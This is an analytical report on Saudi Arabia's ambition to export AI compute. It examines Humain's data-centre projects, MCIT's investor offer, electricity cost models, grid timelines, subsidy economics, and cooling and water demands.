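# Saudi Arabia's plan to export AI computing power, and the debate over Gulf data centres

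## What Saudi Arabia offers, and how much it has built

An AI data centre is a building or campus that houses large numbers of specialised chips and the electrical and cooling equipment they need. Companies use the chips for training, which builds an AI model, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. The chips' processing capacity, sold or rented as a service, is called compute. Requests and answers travel by fibre-optic cable, so customers can be on another continent, and a country that rents out chips on its own soil to foreign customers is in effect exporting compute. The industry measures capacity by electrical power, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). Some figures cover only the computers (the IT load), while others cover the whole facility, including cooling, and Saudi officials and companies often do not specify which they mean.

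Saudi Arabia hopes to build an industry exporting AI computing power. The Ministry of Communications and Information Technology (MCIT) runs the policy, and its minister, Abdullah Alswaha, is the policy's chief advocate abroad. Humain, an AI company, is responsible for most of the planned building. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), launched Humain in May 2025. The state oil company Aramco holds a 49% stake in it, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026).

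### The minister's argument

Alswaha was making the argument in its present form by January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. MCIT's *Saudi Arabia a Trusted Global Partner in Building the AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that he told one audience that energy had been central to the 20th century and computing power was defining the 21st, so the energy gap of the past had become a computing gap. On a panel transcribed in Digital Watch's *Converging Technologies to Win* (2026), he said that the kingdom had powered the industrial age and "It's only natural that we energize the intelligent age." The moderator, the MIT scientist Andrew McAfee, asked whether the aim was only to equip Saudi institutions or also to compete globally. Alswaha answered that the ambition was global.

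He also told the panel that AI faces an "energy wall" because the world needs 83 GW, and that the kingdom has already allocated land and energy for more than 10 GW. He quoted a price of 11 US cents per million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) but did not name the model. Small models cost much less to run than large ones, so the price is hard to compare with anyone else's.

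Besides energy, Alswaha cited capital, land and long-term planning as Saudi Arabia's advantages, according to MCIT's *Saudi Arabia Is the World's Ideal Partner to Bridge Computing Gap* (2026), an official account of the same panel. At a Microsoft event in Riyadh in February, he said that leadership in AI takes computing, capital and customers, and that the kingdom provides all three to partners who want to expand from there to world markets, as MCIT reported in *With HRH the Crown Prince's Support, Saudi Arabia Advances Global AI Standing* (2026). He repeated this case in July at LEAP East, a technology fair in Hong Kong, and added geography. He argued that Asia's eastern economies make most of the world's semiconductors and that Saudi Arabia can link them to markets further west, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported in *Saudi Arabia Can Become Global AI Hub Connecting East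 and West* (2026).

Rajit Nanda, chief executive of the Riyadh data centre developer DataVolt, expects Saudi Arabia to be among the largest exporters of computing power within eight to ten years, much as it is with crude oil, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia bets on exporting computing, AI to the world* (2026). The comparison is generous to the kingdom. Oil is found only in certain places, but anyone with chips, electricity and a fibre connection can produce computing power, and Saudi Arabia must import the chips, the best of them under American export licences. Cheap energy does give it an advantage, but the size of that advantage depends on energy's share of the total cost.

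Customers are the weakest part of the formula. The kingdom has land, energy and capital from oil, but it has to win foreign buyers from rivals who already have them. In September, Alswaha sought customers in California. He met Ben Horowitz of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and Alfred Lin of Sequoia Capital, and offered to connect their portfolio start-ups with Humain's computing capacity, according to MCIT's *Communications Minister Discusses Strengthening Saudi Arabia's AI Partnerships in Silicon Valley* (2026).

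### The written offer

MCIT sets out its terms for investors and developers in a prospectus, *KSA's National Service Catalogue for AI Data Centers* (August 2026). A new AI Office inside the ministry acts as their single point of contact for land, power, water, cables, permits and funding. MCIT describes the goal as a "regional AI hub" in one place and a global hub in another, and exports matter far more to a global hub.

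The first thing Saudi Arabia offers is power. MCIT advertises about 12.8 GW of available capacity across the grid, more than the entire generating capacity of Ireland, New Zealand or Serbia. Alswaha has given other figures. In January he spoke of more than 10 GW of land and energy ready for use. In September, in Silicon Valley, he spoke of plans for over 14 GW of computing capacity (Arab News, *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access*, 2026), which requires buildings and chips as well as power. MCIT does not break the 12.8 GW down by site or state how much of it a data centre could draw without new lines and substations.

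Humain, at least, still has to build grid connections. On 8 November 2026 it signed two loans with the state's National Infrastructure Fund, known as Infra, together worth up to $667 million. According to Nexithon Technologies, up to $293 million pays for chips with an IT load of about 25 MW, and up to $373 million pays for substations, transmission lines and grid connections sized for as much as 1 GW of future IT load. The larger loan therefore pays for getting power to sites, even though spare power is Saudi Arabia's main selling point. This is consistent with the 12.8 GW figure, but it means that "available" power is available on the grid as a whole, not necessarily at a given site.

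For the electricity itself MCIT offers "globally competitive" tariffs, locked in for 15 years, and contrasts them with volatile prices in Europe, the United States and Asia. It publishes no price. An investor reading the catalogue learns how long the tariff will last and nothing about its level, so the central claim of the Saudi case, that power there is cheap, has no number in the document that sells it. (What a low price would be worth to a buyer of compute is the subject of the next section.)

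The land terms are more concrete. MCIT lists more than 80 sq km of development-ready land in 50 plots, and gives priority to five "superclusters" near power, water and fibre. The five are listed at 5.8, 19, 3, 24 and 14 sq km, a total of 65.8. Some plots may lie outside the clusters, though MCIT's catalogue has no explanation for the difference. The difference hardly matters in practice, because land will not be the limiting factor. Humain alone had acquired 211 plots by March 2026, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Humain Secures 211 Land Plots in Saudi Arabia for Gigawatt-Scale AI Expansion* (2026).

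The ministry promises long-term financing from a dedicated budget for capital spending, with a decision from Infra within four months of a complete application. Further incentives, such as state funding for infrastructure, depend on the deal, and the AI Office promises a decision on those within four weeks. Qualifying projects pay no customs duty on imported AI chips. MCIT does not publish the size of the budget or the criteria for qualifying. Across most of the catalogue, the state commits to deadlines for its own decisions (under two months to allocate land, two months from masterplan to building permit) but leaves prices to negotiation. Foreign governments and companies can also ask for special legal status for their data under a Global AI Hub Law, which affects control of the machines more than their cost.

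Speed may matter more than any of this to a company that cannot get a grid connection at home, and MCIT's catalogue gives two different times to market. It lists 10 to 24 months under permitting and contracting. Under power, it lists less than 30 months "including full-scale grid connection", with a footnote that reads "Less than 27-30 months". The shorter range most likely describes a site that opens on temporary or partial power, which MCIT offers within six months, and the longer one a site with its full supply. The longer figure is the relevant one for a large buyer. A developer who signed in August 2026 and needed all 30 months would have full power in February 2029, less than two years before the end of 2030, when MCIT wants 3 GW of AI data centres in place.

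### The construction record

Saudi Arabia is working towards that target from a small but fast-growing base. It had 68 MW of data centres of all kinds in 2021 and 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026, according to official data cited in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026). The ministry's own figures are similar. Alswaha gave more than 440 MW in February and 467 MW in July, and the catalogue gives "~470MW" on one page and "500MW+" on another. The 2024 figure was 290.5 MW, counting IT load only. The 2021 and 2026 totals may not use that measure, so the growth since 2024 is uncertain, but capacity has clearly grown since 2021. Alswaha puts the kingdom's share of all operating capacity in the Middle East and North Africa at 47%.

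To get from 467 MW to 3 GW by the end of 2030, Saudi Arabia would have to add about 530 MW a year, which is more than it has built in its history. Between 2021 and early 2026 it added between 80 and 95 MW a year. Reaching the next target, 6.9 GW by 2034, would then take almost 1 GW a year. If anything, the comparison understates the task, because the 467 MW includes ordinary data centres for banks, telecoms companies and ministries, while the catalogue's 3 GW is for AI data centres alone. But 3 GW is less than a quarter of the 12.8 GW of advertised power, so if the kingdom misses the target, a national shortage of electricity will probably not be the reason.

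Humain plans to have 1.9 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034, so the national targets depend largely on one company. Its first sites, in Riyadh and Dammam, were due to open in the second quarter of 2026. Capacity's *How Humain plans to use US chips* (2025) gave their initial size as up to 100 MW. In March 2026, when both were still under construction, MEA Tech Watch reported 100 MW each. The capacity Humain already runs appears to be smaller. Its cloud service on chips from Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI processors, is live and more than 90% in use, and the company plans to expand it to roughly 35 MW by mid-2027, Middle East AI News reports. The high use suggests demand, though the user the outlet names is domestic, the Saudi Ministry of Commerce.

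In October Humain invited bids for a 100 MW site at Al-Saad in Riyadh, with an option to double it. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) put the construction contract at about $1 billion, or about $10 billion per gigawatt. MCIT's catalogue lists $130 billion of cumulative capital funding alongside its 3 GW target, or about $43 billion per gigawatt. Chips presumably account for most of the difference.

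Finding that money has become harder. The PIF has told its companies to draw less on the state, and Humain is preparing a stock market listing by 2029 and seeking $2.5 billion from outside investors for data centres. Kurt Davis Jr of the advisory firm Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that Humain would then be listing in the middle of construction, with most of its capital spending still ahead. Humain says its timetable is on track despite the war between the United States and Iran.

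Oxagon, the industrial city within the NEOM development on the Red Sea coast, is the best test of the export claim. In February 2025 NEOM and DataVolt agreed on a $5 billion data centre project there, with a first phase of 1.5 GW to be in operation by 2028. DataVolt and Humain have now started construction, and MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) gives a new schedule of 100 MW in 2028, as part of a 360 MW phase, and 1.5 GW eventually. The partners now expect to have a fifteenth of the capacity first planned for 2028. Work started eighteen months after the agreement, and even an opening on the first day of 2028 would come 35 months after signature, longer than the catalogue's slower estimate. However, the agreement predates the catalogue, and the AI Office may do better. DataVolt is also trying to shorten its development times, according to Martin's *Saudi Arabian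 data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* (2026). The title indicates that the company wants to sell computing power abroad, though MEED describes the customers as both domestic and international.

### Sales to foreign customers

Oxagon has one prospective tenant, the AI cloud provider Nebius. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) calls it the campus's first customer, but Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus* describes a preliminary framework agreement for up to 50 MW, half of the first 100 MW.

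News of a second foreign buyer came on the same day in October. Humain is expanding its work with Nvidia by up to 84 MW, and The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that 50 MW of it would go to an unnamed American customer. According to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026), Humain plans to install 14 MW of current Nvidia chips (about 6,000) from the last quarter of 2026, then 70 MW of next-generation chips (about 21,000). The American customer's share is targeted for June 2027, subject to final agreements. Humain has not made clear whether the 84 MW is additional to what it had already promised, such as the data centres of up to 500 MW over five years that Nvidia announced in May 2025.

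The largest sale so far is to Together AI, a San Francisco company that rents out computing power to AI developers. In August 2026 Together AI and Humain announced a new 250 MW data centre in Saudi Arabia to serve global demand. According to Techstrong IT, it would give Together AI 120,000 chips and roughly triple its capacity, with the first 7,000 chips due by November and the rest in 2027. Washington Examiner's *American AI startup to set up camp in Saudi Arabia* (2026) presented the deal as a way round local opposition to data centres in the United States, which lends some support to the Saudi argument about scarcity elsewhere.

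But Together AI and Humain share an investor. Aramco, which has a stake in Humain, also owns the venture arm that led Together AI's $800 million funding round in July, a month before the announcement, as Middle East AI News noted. Humain plans to use its own $10 billion venture fund in a similar way, investing only in companies that commit either to doing some of their computing in Saudi data centres or to employing people in the country. It is not improper for a seller to finance its buyers, and Together AI expects more than $5 billion of revenue in the site's first year. Still, the capital in Alswaha's formula is helping to attract customers, so a sale of this kind is weaker evidence that Saudi compute is cheap or good than a sale to a buyer with no Saudi money behind it.

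The projects involving the best-known names are also the least advanced. In November 2025 Elon Musk announced that his AI company xAI planned a 500 MW data centre with Humain, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025). Nine months later MCIT's catalogue still featured Musk's remark that "500 megawatts is just the beginning", but gave no site or date for the data centre. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, has two Saudi projects. One is an "AI Zone" in Riyadh, where AWS and Humain plan to install up to 150,000 AI chips for customers worldwide (Amazon, 2025). The other is a $5.3 billion cloud region, a group of data centres for general computing, which is expected to open in December 2026, according to ServerNews' *Саудовскую Аравию превращают в крупный ИИ-хаб* (2026). The cloud region is much closer to completion,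 but it is meant to give users in the kingdom fast service and let them keep their data there, so it adds little to exports.

Chip suppliers have also announced large projects. Fortune (2025) listed 500 MW from AMD, Nvidia's main rival, and 200 MW from Qualcomm. AMD, the network equipment maker Cisco and Humain have since made a first installation, and Fierce Network's *HUMAIN taps AMD, Cisco and Together AI* gives their joint plan as up to 250 MW from the second half of 2027 and up to 1 GW by 2030. Adding all these figures together could count the same capacity more than once, because one megawatt can appear in a chip deal, a building plan and a tenant agreement. The table sorts the main projects by progress. The companies mostly do not specify whether their figures cover IT load or the whole facility.

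| Stage | Project | Capacity | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating | All Saudi data centres, AI and other | 467 MW | First quarter of 2026 | Hancock |
| Operating, expanding | Humain's Nvidia cloud | About 35 MW when expanded | Mid-2027 | Middle East AI News |
| Under construction in March 2026 | Humain, Riyadh and Dammam | 100 MW each | Due second quarter of 2026 | MEA Tech Watch |
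| Under construction | Humain and DataVolt, Oxagon | 100 MW | 2028 | MEED |
| Out to tender | Humain, Al-Saad | 100 MW, option for 200 MW | None given | MEED |
| Partnership agreed | Together AI | 250 MW | 2027 | Techstrong IT |
| Preliminary agreement | Nebius, within Oxagon's 100 MW | Up to 50 MW | 2028 | Telecompaper |
| Subject to final agreement | Unnamed US customer | 50 MW | June 2027 | EconoTimes |
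| Announced | xAI | 500 MW | None given | Bloomberg |
| Announced | AWS AI Zone, Riyadh | Up to 150,000 chips | None given | Amazon |

Together AI, Nebius and the unnamed American company would take a combined 350 MW, about an eighth of the 2030 target. Only Together AI's agreement has gone beyond preliminary or conditional terms, and most of its chips are not due until 2027.

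## How much cheap electricity lowers the cost of AI computing

MCIT publishes no electricity price for data centres, so estimates of the cost of Saudi computing have to use a price that other customers pay. The fullest estimate comes from the King Abdullah Petroleum Studies and Research Center (KAPSARC), a think tank that advises the Saudi energy sector. In *AI and Energy*, Alshehri, AlFattani and colleagues (2025) used the cloud computing tariff of 18 halalas per kilowatt-hour (kWh), or about 4.8 US cents. The industrial tariff was 20 halalas. They note that the government had not yet decided what AI data centres would pay.

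### The KAPSARC model

The model adds up what a data centre costs over its life and divides the total by all the computation it performs. Costs and computation in later years count for less, because the model discounts both at the project's cost of capital. The result is the lowest price per unit of computation at which the operator breaks even:

unit cost = [c + Σ (αpkt + dc) / (1 + r)^i] ÷ [γ Σ kt / (1 + r)^i]

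Here c is the upfront cost per kilowatt of IT load, d is yearly maintenance as a share of c, p is the electricity price, t is the number of hours in a year, and r is the cost of capital. The load factor k is the computers' average load as a share of their maximum, and the chip efficiency γ is the computation the chips perform per kilowatt. The power usage effectiveness (PUE), α, is a facility's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. The sums run over the project's 15 years.

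Running costs and output are the same every year, so the formula simplifies to one year's cost divided by one year's output. A kilowatt of IT load costs $10,000 upfront, or about $1,195 a year over 15 years at 10%, with the first payment due at once. Maintenance is 10% of the upfront cost, or $1,000 a year. With an 80% load and a PUE of 1.5, the average for existing Saudi data centres, electricity costs 0.8 × 8,760 hours × 1.5 × 4.8 cents, or $505 a year. The total is $2,700 a year. At the assumed chip efficiency, a kilowatt of IT load performs about 5,300 EFLOP a year (an EFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations), so each EFLOP costs $0.51, the paper's headline result.

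Electricity is nearly 19% of that total, so even free power would lower the cost of Saudi computing by no more than 19%. In the same paper, Alshehri and colleagues write that operators in the kingdom can achieve a total cost of ownership (all the costs of building, equipping and running a site) up to 30% below comparable markets. They took that figure from a keynote speech by Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, not from their model, though Marks presents it as KAPSARC's estimate in *The Landlord Question*, an analysis for the Arab Gulf States Institute (AGSI). On the model's inputs, cheap power alone would give Saudi Arabia a 30% advantage only over a cool-climate site paying about 21 cents per kWh, more than four times the Saudi tariff.

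The gap is much smaller in the paper's international comparison. An earlier study put the cost of computing at $1.00 to $1.20 per EFLOP in places with electricity at 7.5 to 12.5 cents and a PUE of 1.12. Adjusted for the less efficient chips in that study, the Saudi figure is $1.07, about 3% below the midpoint of that range.

Alshehri and colleagues also varied the inputs one at a time. For a site with a PUE of 1.7, they report that doubling the tariff raises the cost from roughly $0.55 to above $0.60, an increase of "at least" 10%. Their formula gives a larger increase, from $0.52 to $0.63, or about 21%. Idle chips raise the unit cost more than expensive electricity does. If the average load falls from 80% to 40%, the unit cost rises by about 80%, because the operator has paid for the chips whether or not anyone uses them. A drop of ten percentage points, to 70%, adds 12%, which is more than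 the operator would save if the state halved the tariff. This is the paper's most important result for an exporter that has yet to sign most of its customers.

Doubling chip efficiency halves the unit cost, but only because the model assumes that better chips cost no more per kilowatt. Cheaper borrowing also lowers the unit cost. According to the paper, Saudi projects may be able to borrow at less than 10%, and at 6% the unit cost would fall by about 8%, nearly as much as from halving the electricity price.

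### The same tariff with current chips

The weak point of the KAPSARC model is its assumptions about hardware. It assumes an upfront cost of $10,000 per kilowatt, which is about what Humain expects to pay for construction alone at Al-Saad, and the chips cost far more than the building. It also assumes that the same equipment stays in service for 15 years, but AI companies replace their chips much sooner.

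The research organisation Epoch AI has modelled a site with newer equipment. Its example is a US data centre with 1 GW of IT load, owned by a large cloud company and filled with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 servers. It costs $8.5 billion a year, including the yearly share of the upfront spending. Epoch AI assumes a PUE of 1.14, average use of 71% and electricity at 8.34 cents per kWh, an average of state industrial prices weighted by where companies build data centres. The annual electricity bill is therefore

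1,000,000 kW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 = about $591 million,

or 7% of the total. At the Saudi cloud tariff the same site would pay $340 million, a saving of 3% of its annual cost. But a hot climate makes cooling harder, and at the Saudi average PUE of 1.5 the bill is $448 million and the saving shrinks to 1.7%.

Even that may be out of date, because Saudi Arabia is raising its tariffs on 1 January 2027. Industrial customers will pay 23 halalas per kWh, and commercial customers will pay 25 for the first 6,000 kWh a month and 35 above that, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *21 هللة للكهرباء السكنية وريال للمياه في السعودية من أول يناير* (2026). The newspaper lists no new rate for cloud computing. The table applies each tariff to Epoch AI's site and keeps every other cost at its American level.

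| Saudi tariff | Price per kWh | Change in annual cost, PUE 1.14 | Change in annual cost, PUE 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing, 2025 | 4.8 cents | −3.0% | −1.7% |
| Industrial, 2025 | 5.3 cents | −2.5% | −1.1% |
| Industrial, 2027 | 6.1 cents | −1.8% | −0.2% |
| Commercial above 6,000 kWh a month, 2027 | 9.3 cents | +0.8% | +3.3% |

At the new industrial rate and the average Saudi PUE, Saudi Arabia's electricity cost advantage over the United States almost disappears. At the commercial rate, Saudi electricity would cost more than American electricity. To gain a substantial advantage, a large buyer would now need a discount on the published rates. Such a buyer would presumably negotiate one, and MCIT offers to fix a tariff for 15 years.

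Electricity makes up 19% of the cost in the KAPSARC model and 7% in Epoch AI's, mainly because the models differ on the other costs. Per kilowatt of IT load, electricity costs $505 a year in the KAPSARC model and $591 in Epoch AI's, while the other costs total about $2,200 and $7,900 respectively. Epoch AI's figure for the other costs is closer to Saudi Arabia's own plans, which imply capital spending of about $43,000 per kilowatt. Using that capital spending in the KAPSARC formula lowers electricity's share to between 5% and 8%, depending on whether maintenance costs rise in proportion to the price of the equipment.

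Epoch AI's total is uncertain, mostly because nobody knows how long the chips will stay useful. The site costs about $13 billion a year if IT equipment lasts three years, and $7 billion if it lasts seven. Either change is many times larger than any direct saving from a Saudi tariff. Cheap power could still have an indirect effect, by letting a site keep old chips in service after a competitor has switched them off. Once an operator has paid for its chips, they are worth running as long as they earn more than their running costs, and electricity is a large part of those costs. This longer use of chips is probably the best argument for Saudi electricity on price, and it applies more to inference on older hardware than to training the most advanced models.

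### What a faster connection is worth

Annual cost leaves out the income a company loses while it waits for power. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a June paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimates that loss. It models a 100 MW data centre, also with GB200 servers, in ten countries, including the UAE but not Saudi Arabia.

They measure a site's value to its owner as twelve years of after-tax cash flow plus a resale value at the end, all discounted at about 6% a year after inflation. They assume that an hour on a GB200 chip rents for $10 at first and less as newer chips arrive, that customers use 70% of the capacity, and that the owner replaces the chips every four years. An American site is worth about $10 billion on these assumptions.

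A one-year delay lowers that value by $543 million, or about 5.5%, while doubling the price of electricity lowers it by $441 million. The site would earn nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, so a late start postpones much revenue while the money already spent on construction earns nothing. Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that a company should be willing to pay at least double the American price for power if it could start a year sooner.

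Their figures also allow a rough estimate of what the Saudi discount is worth. In the model, the loss from more expensive electricity is proportional to the price increase, so the gain from cheaper electricity should be proportional to the price cut. Going from the 7.5 cents they assume for the United States to the old Saudi cloud tariff of 4.8 cents would add about $160 million to the value of a 100 MW site. That is less than the $178 million cost of a three-month delay, even before allowing for extra cooling, and the discount at the new industrial rate is worth about half as much. The comparison is approximate because the model discounts by whole years and handles short delays unevenly (a six-month delay costs $353 million, well over half the cost of a one-year delay).

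The view that delay matters more than electricity prices also depends on computing staying scarce. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that power costs matter more when data centres are less profitable. If too many data centres are built and rental prices collapse, cheap electricity could determine which ones stay open. But Saudi Arabia would then be selling computing power in an oversupplied market while still paying off expensive chips.

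For now, buyers gain more from getting Saudi electricity soon than from getting it cheaply. Christian Bruch, the chief executive of Siemens Energy, said in October that Saudi Arabia can supply AI data centres with electricity faster than the United States can (Arab News, *Saudi Arabia can power AI data centers at faster pace than US*, 2026). His company sells power equipment, so he has a commercial interest in Saudi expansion, but he is also well placed to compare the two countries' projects.

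The published timetables show less of a lead. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an American site takes 30 months to begin operating if it waits for the grid and 18 if it starts on its own gas turbines, an average of 24. The UAE's average is about 22. MCIT promises a full grid connection in less than 30 months, with temporary or partial power within six. The early supply is the more attractive offer, if it is large enough to run a useful number of chips. Otherwise, Saudi Arabia matches the ordinary American wait and is faster only than unusually slow sites. Alshehri and colleagues cite connection queues of more than seven years in parts of Northern Virginia, which give companies stuck in them good reason to look abroad.

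The UAE's shorter timetable puts it first of the ten countries, with a site there worth 3.5% more than an American one. That estimate ignores the 2026 war with Iran. If a short war causes a six-month delay, raises construction costs other than IT equipment by 10%, and adds war insurance at 0.5% of capital spending a year, the Emirati site is worth 1.7% less than the American one. In a prolonged war, with a full year's delay and both the cost increase and the insurance rate doubled, it is worth 7.8% less and the UAE drops to sixth. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call these estimates highly uncertain, and a Saudi site would face different risks. Still, the loss of about five percentage points in the short-war case is larger than any saving in the tariff table above.

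### Who pays for the cheap power

A low tariff saves the customer money, but the state may be covering part of the cost. Marks argues that the kingdom can afford this while data centres use about 1% of national electricity. In KAPSARC's high-growth scenario, they use more than 11% by 2030. Marks warns that at that level, the gap between the tariff and the cost of supply could become a fiscal liability. The government would have to absorb that cost or pass it on to utilities, industry, households or the data centres. If the data centres paid, their price advantage would narrow. The January increase shows that the government is willing to raise prices, including for households, whose rates will rise by as much as 16.7%, according to MEED. There is no sign that data centres are the reason for that increase.

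Whether there is a gap at all depends on how one values the fuel. Middle East Eye's *Saudi Arabia's unbeatable AI pitch?* (October 2025) quotes three experts. Greg Priddy of the Center for the National Interest, a Washington think tank, called cheap electricity the kingdom's one real comparative advantage in AI and said that by almost every other measure it would be better to build elsewhere. Pierre Pinson of Imperial College London said that the price of electricity in Saudi Arabia is "whatever the government wants it to be". Ellen Wald, who wrote a history of the Saudi oil business, said that if the country burns crude oil to run data centres, "they essentially pay nothing".

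Wald's point is easy to test using the cost of producing oil. Saudi Arabia still generates just over a third of its electricity from crude and fuel oil. Burning a barrel of crude releases about 1,700 kWh of heat, which a power station with 35% efficiency turns into roughly 600 kWh of electricity. Producing the barrel costs less than $10, so the fuel costs under 1.7 cents per kWh. The tariff of 4.8 cents covers that and leaves more than 3 cents per kWh for the power station and the grid.

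But the kingdom could export the oil instead of burning it for electricity. At $60 a barrel, the oil burned to generate each kilowatt-hour is worth 10 cents, and at $100, a level that prices passed in 2022, it is worth nearly 17. A data centre on the 4.8-cent tariff pays about $29 for the electricity from one barrel. Whenever crude sells for more than that, the state would earn more by exporting it, even before counting the cost of building and running the power station.

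A site like Epoch AI's, with 1 GW of IT load and a PUE of 1.5, would need about 15.5 million barrels a year if it ran entirely on crude. Exported at $60 a barrel, that oil would bring in about $930 million, while the site would pay $448 million for its electricity. The state would give up about $480 million a year to save the customer about $140 million compared with the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that money spent on subsidising electricity for data centres is "likely to be money wasted", because the projects are profitable enough without it. They were writing about democracies, but on these numbers the argument also applies to Saudi Arabia.

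Priddy told Middle East Eye that Saudi Arabia could raise output by half a million barrels a day for data centres alone "and not give up anything on exports". That would be enough for more than 11 GW of IT load. If the kingdom is holding back oil it could pump because extra exports would lower the world price, then burning a barrel at home displaces no sale today, and the lower figure is closer to the true cost. That figure is still too low, because oil left in the ground can be sold later. The right value lies between the cost of production and the export price, and it moves towards the export price when the market is tight.

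Natural gas, which supplies about 60% of Saudi electricity, improves the economics for the kingdom, but by less than it seems. Priddy expects the country's new shale gas to be used at home rather than exported, so using it to power data centres would not reduce gas export revenue. But as long as Saudi power stations still burn oil, the gas used by a data centre could instead have replaced some of that oil, freeing it for sale.

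The state also has to pay for new power stations and lines. Al-Kinani (2026), in *Saudi Arabia’s AI race puts power infrastructure to the test*, reports that data centres may need another 2.5 to 5 GW of generating capacity by 2030. Existing tariffs reflect a system that the kingdom has largely built already, so they are a poor guide to the cost of adding capacity.

Saudi Arabia has some of the cheapest solar power in the world. Alshehri and colleagues cite a price of 1.04 cents per kWh for the Al-Shuaiba project, but that price applies only while the sun is shining. A data centre runs day and night, and a solar farm produces most of its output in nine or ten hours, so roughly 60% of the site's electricity would have to come from batteries or another source. Each cent that storage adds to the price of a stored kilowatt-hour therefore raises the average price by about 0.6 cents. The farm also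 needs extra panels to charge the batteries and make up for the energy they lose, and backup for dusty or cloudy days adds further cost. Saudi Arabia is aiming for 48,000 megawatt-hours of battery storage across its grid, enough to supply a steady load of 4 GW for twelve hours.

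## Cooling, water, the grid and distance

A data centre turns almost all of its electricity into heat, which it must release outdoors. Removing that heat takes more electricity or water in Riyadh, where summer afternoons are usually hotter than 40°C, than in most places where companies build data centres. Existing Saudi sites have an average PUE of 1.5, while Alshehri and colleagues give about 1.1 for AI data centres in cool climates. For each gigawatt of IT load, a site at the Saudi average uses 500 MW for cooling and electrical losses, compared with about 100 MW at a cool-climate site.

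### How heat leaves a data centre

*Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) describes cooling as a series of loops. Air or liquid carries heat away from the chips. In many data centres it passes the heat to a second loop, which a chiller (a large refrigeration machine) keeps cold, and an outdoor loop then releases the heat into the air. A site's water use depends mostly on the equipment in the outdoor loop.

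A cooling tower sprays warm water through moving air, and the water that evaporates carries heat away. A dry cooler works like a car radiator, with fans blowing air over pipes of hot liquid. It evaporates no water, but the air has to be cooler than the liquid going back to the chips. When the air is too hot, the operator must run chillers or spray water into the incoming air. Evaporative cooling commonly needs 25–35% less power at the summer peak than dry cooling, according to *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026), but it uses the most water on the hottest days.

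Warmer coolant makes dry cooling easier. Nvidia's Rubin servers accept liquid at up to 45°C, according to *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* (Parker, 2026), a post on the company's blog. Masanet uses a rule of thumb that the air must be 5°C cooler than the liquid, so dry coolers could serve these machines until the air reaches 40°C. Ali Heydari, who directs data centre cooling at Nvidia, says in the post that some climates might need chillers for "maybe 1% of the year". Riyadh would need them for longer. If the air there is above 40°C for five hours a day on 100 days, the chillers would run for 500 hours, or about 6% of the year.

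*AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 2026) simulated liquid cooling in 57 cities. None is in Saudi Arabia, but Abu Dhabi was included and proved the most difficult. Dry coolers there needed 50°C coolant to work without chillers for 99.5% of the year. Even so, the modelled PUE for dry cooling was between 1.07 and 1.19 across every combination of climate and coolant temperature, assuming very efficient electrical equipment.

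Warmer coolant makes servers use more power because hotter chips leak more current. The model adds about 0.28% to server power for each degree, so going from 30°C to 45°C raises the servers' consumption by about 4%. PUE counts this increase as part of the computing load, so the ratio improves even though the chips do no extra work.

Measured figures from the Gulf are higher than the modelled ones. AWS's *UAE Sustainability Fact Sheet* reports that average PUE in the Emirates fell from 1.36 in 2023 to 1.25 in 2025, and its *Bahrain Sustainability Fact Sheet* gives 1.33 for 2025. AWS reports a global average of 1.14. The Gulf figures are annual averages from regions that mostly serve general cloud computing, and no operator appears to have published summer readings from a liquid-cooled AI site in the Gulf. A new Saudi site should have a PUE well below 1.5, and an annual average of 1.2 to 1.3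 looks realistic, but no public measurement confirms this.

The annual average PUE also understates the grid connection a site needs. Epoch AI uses a peak PUE (the ratio at full power) of 1.4 for large AI data centres. At that ratio, a site with 1 GW of IT load would need a 1.4 GW connection, even if its average PUE were much lower.

### Water supply and desalination

Alshehri and colleagues cite a figure of up to 25.5 million litres of water a year for a 1 MW data centre. At that rate, a 1 GW site would use about 70,000 cubic metres a day. MCIT lists treated-water capacity of 6 to 7 million cubic metres a day. A 1 GW site would use 1.0–1.2% of that capacity, and 3 GW would use 3–3.5%.

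Most data centres would use less. Evaporating a litre of water removes about 0.67 kWh of heat, so a 1 MW site that removed all its heat this way would evaporate about 13 million litres a year. To reach 25.5 million, it would also have to remove heat from its chillers and flush a lot of water out of its cooling towers to stop salts building up. The table scales the published rates to a site with 1 GW of IT load.

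| Source and type of cooling | Million litres per MW a year | Cubic metres a day for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Alshehri and colleagues, upper figure | 25.5 | 70,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues, evaporative, highest modelled rate at full load | 23.0 | 63,000 |
| Parker, conventional cooling towers | 9.8 | 27,000 |
| Parker, dry coolers in a favourable climate | Near zero | Near zero |

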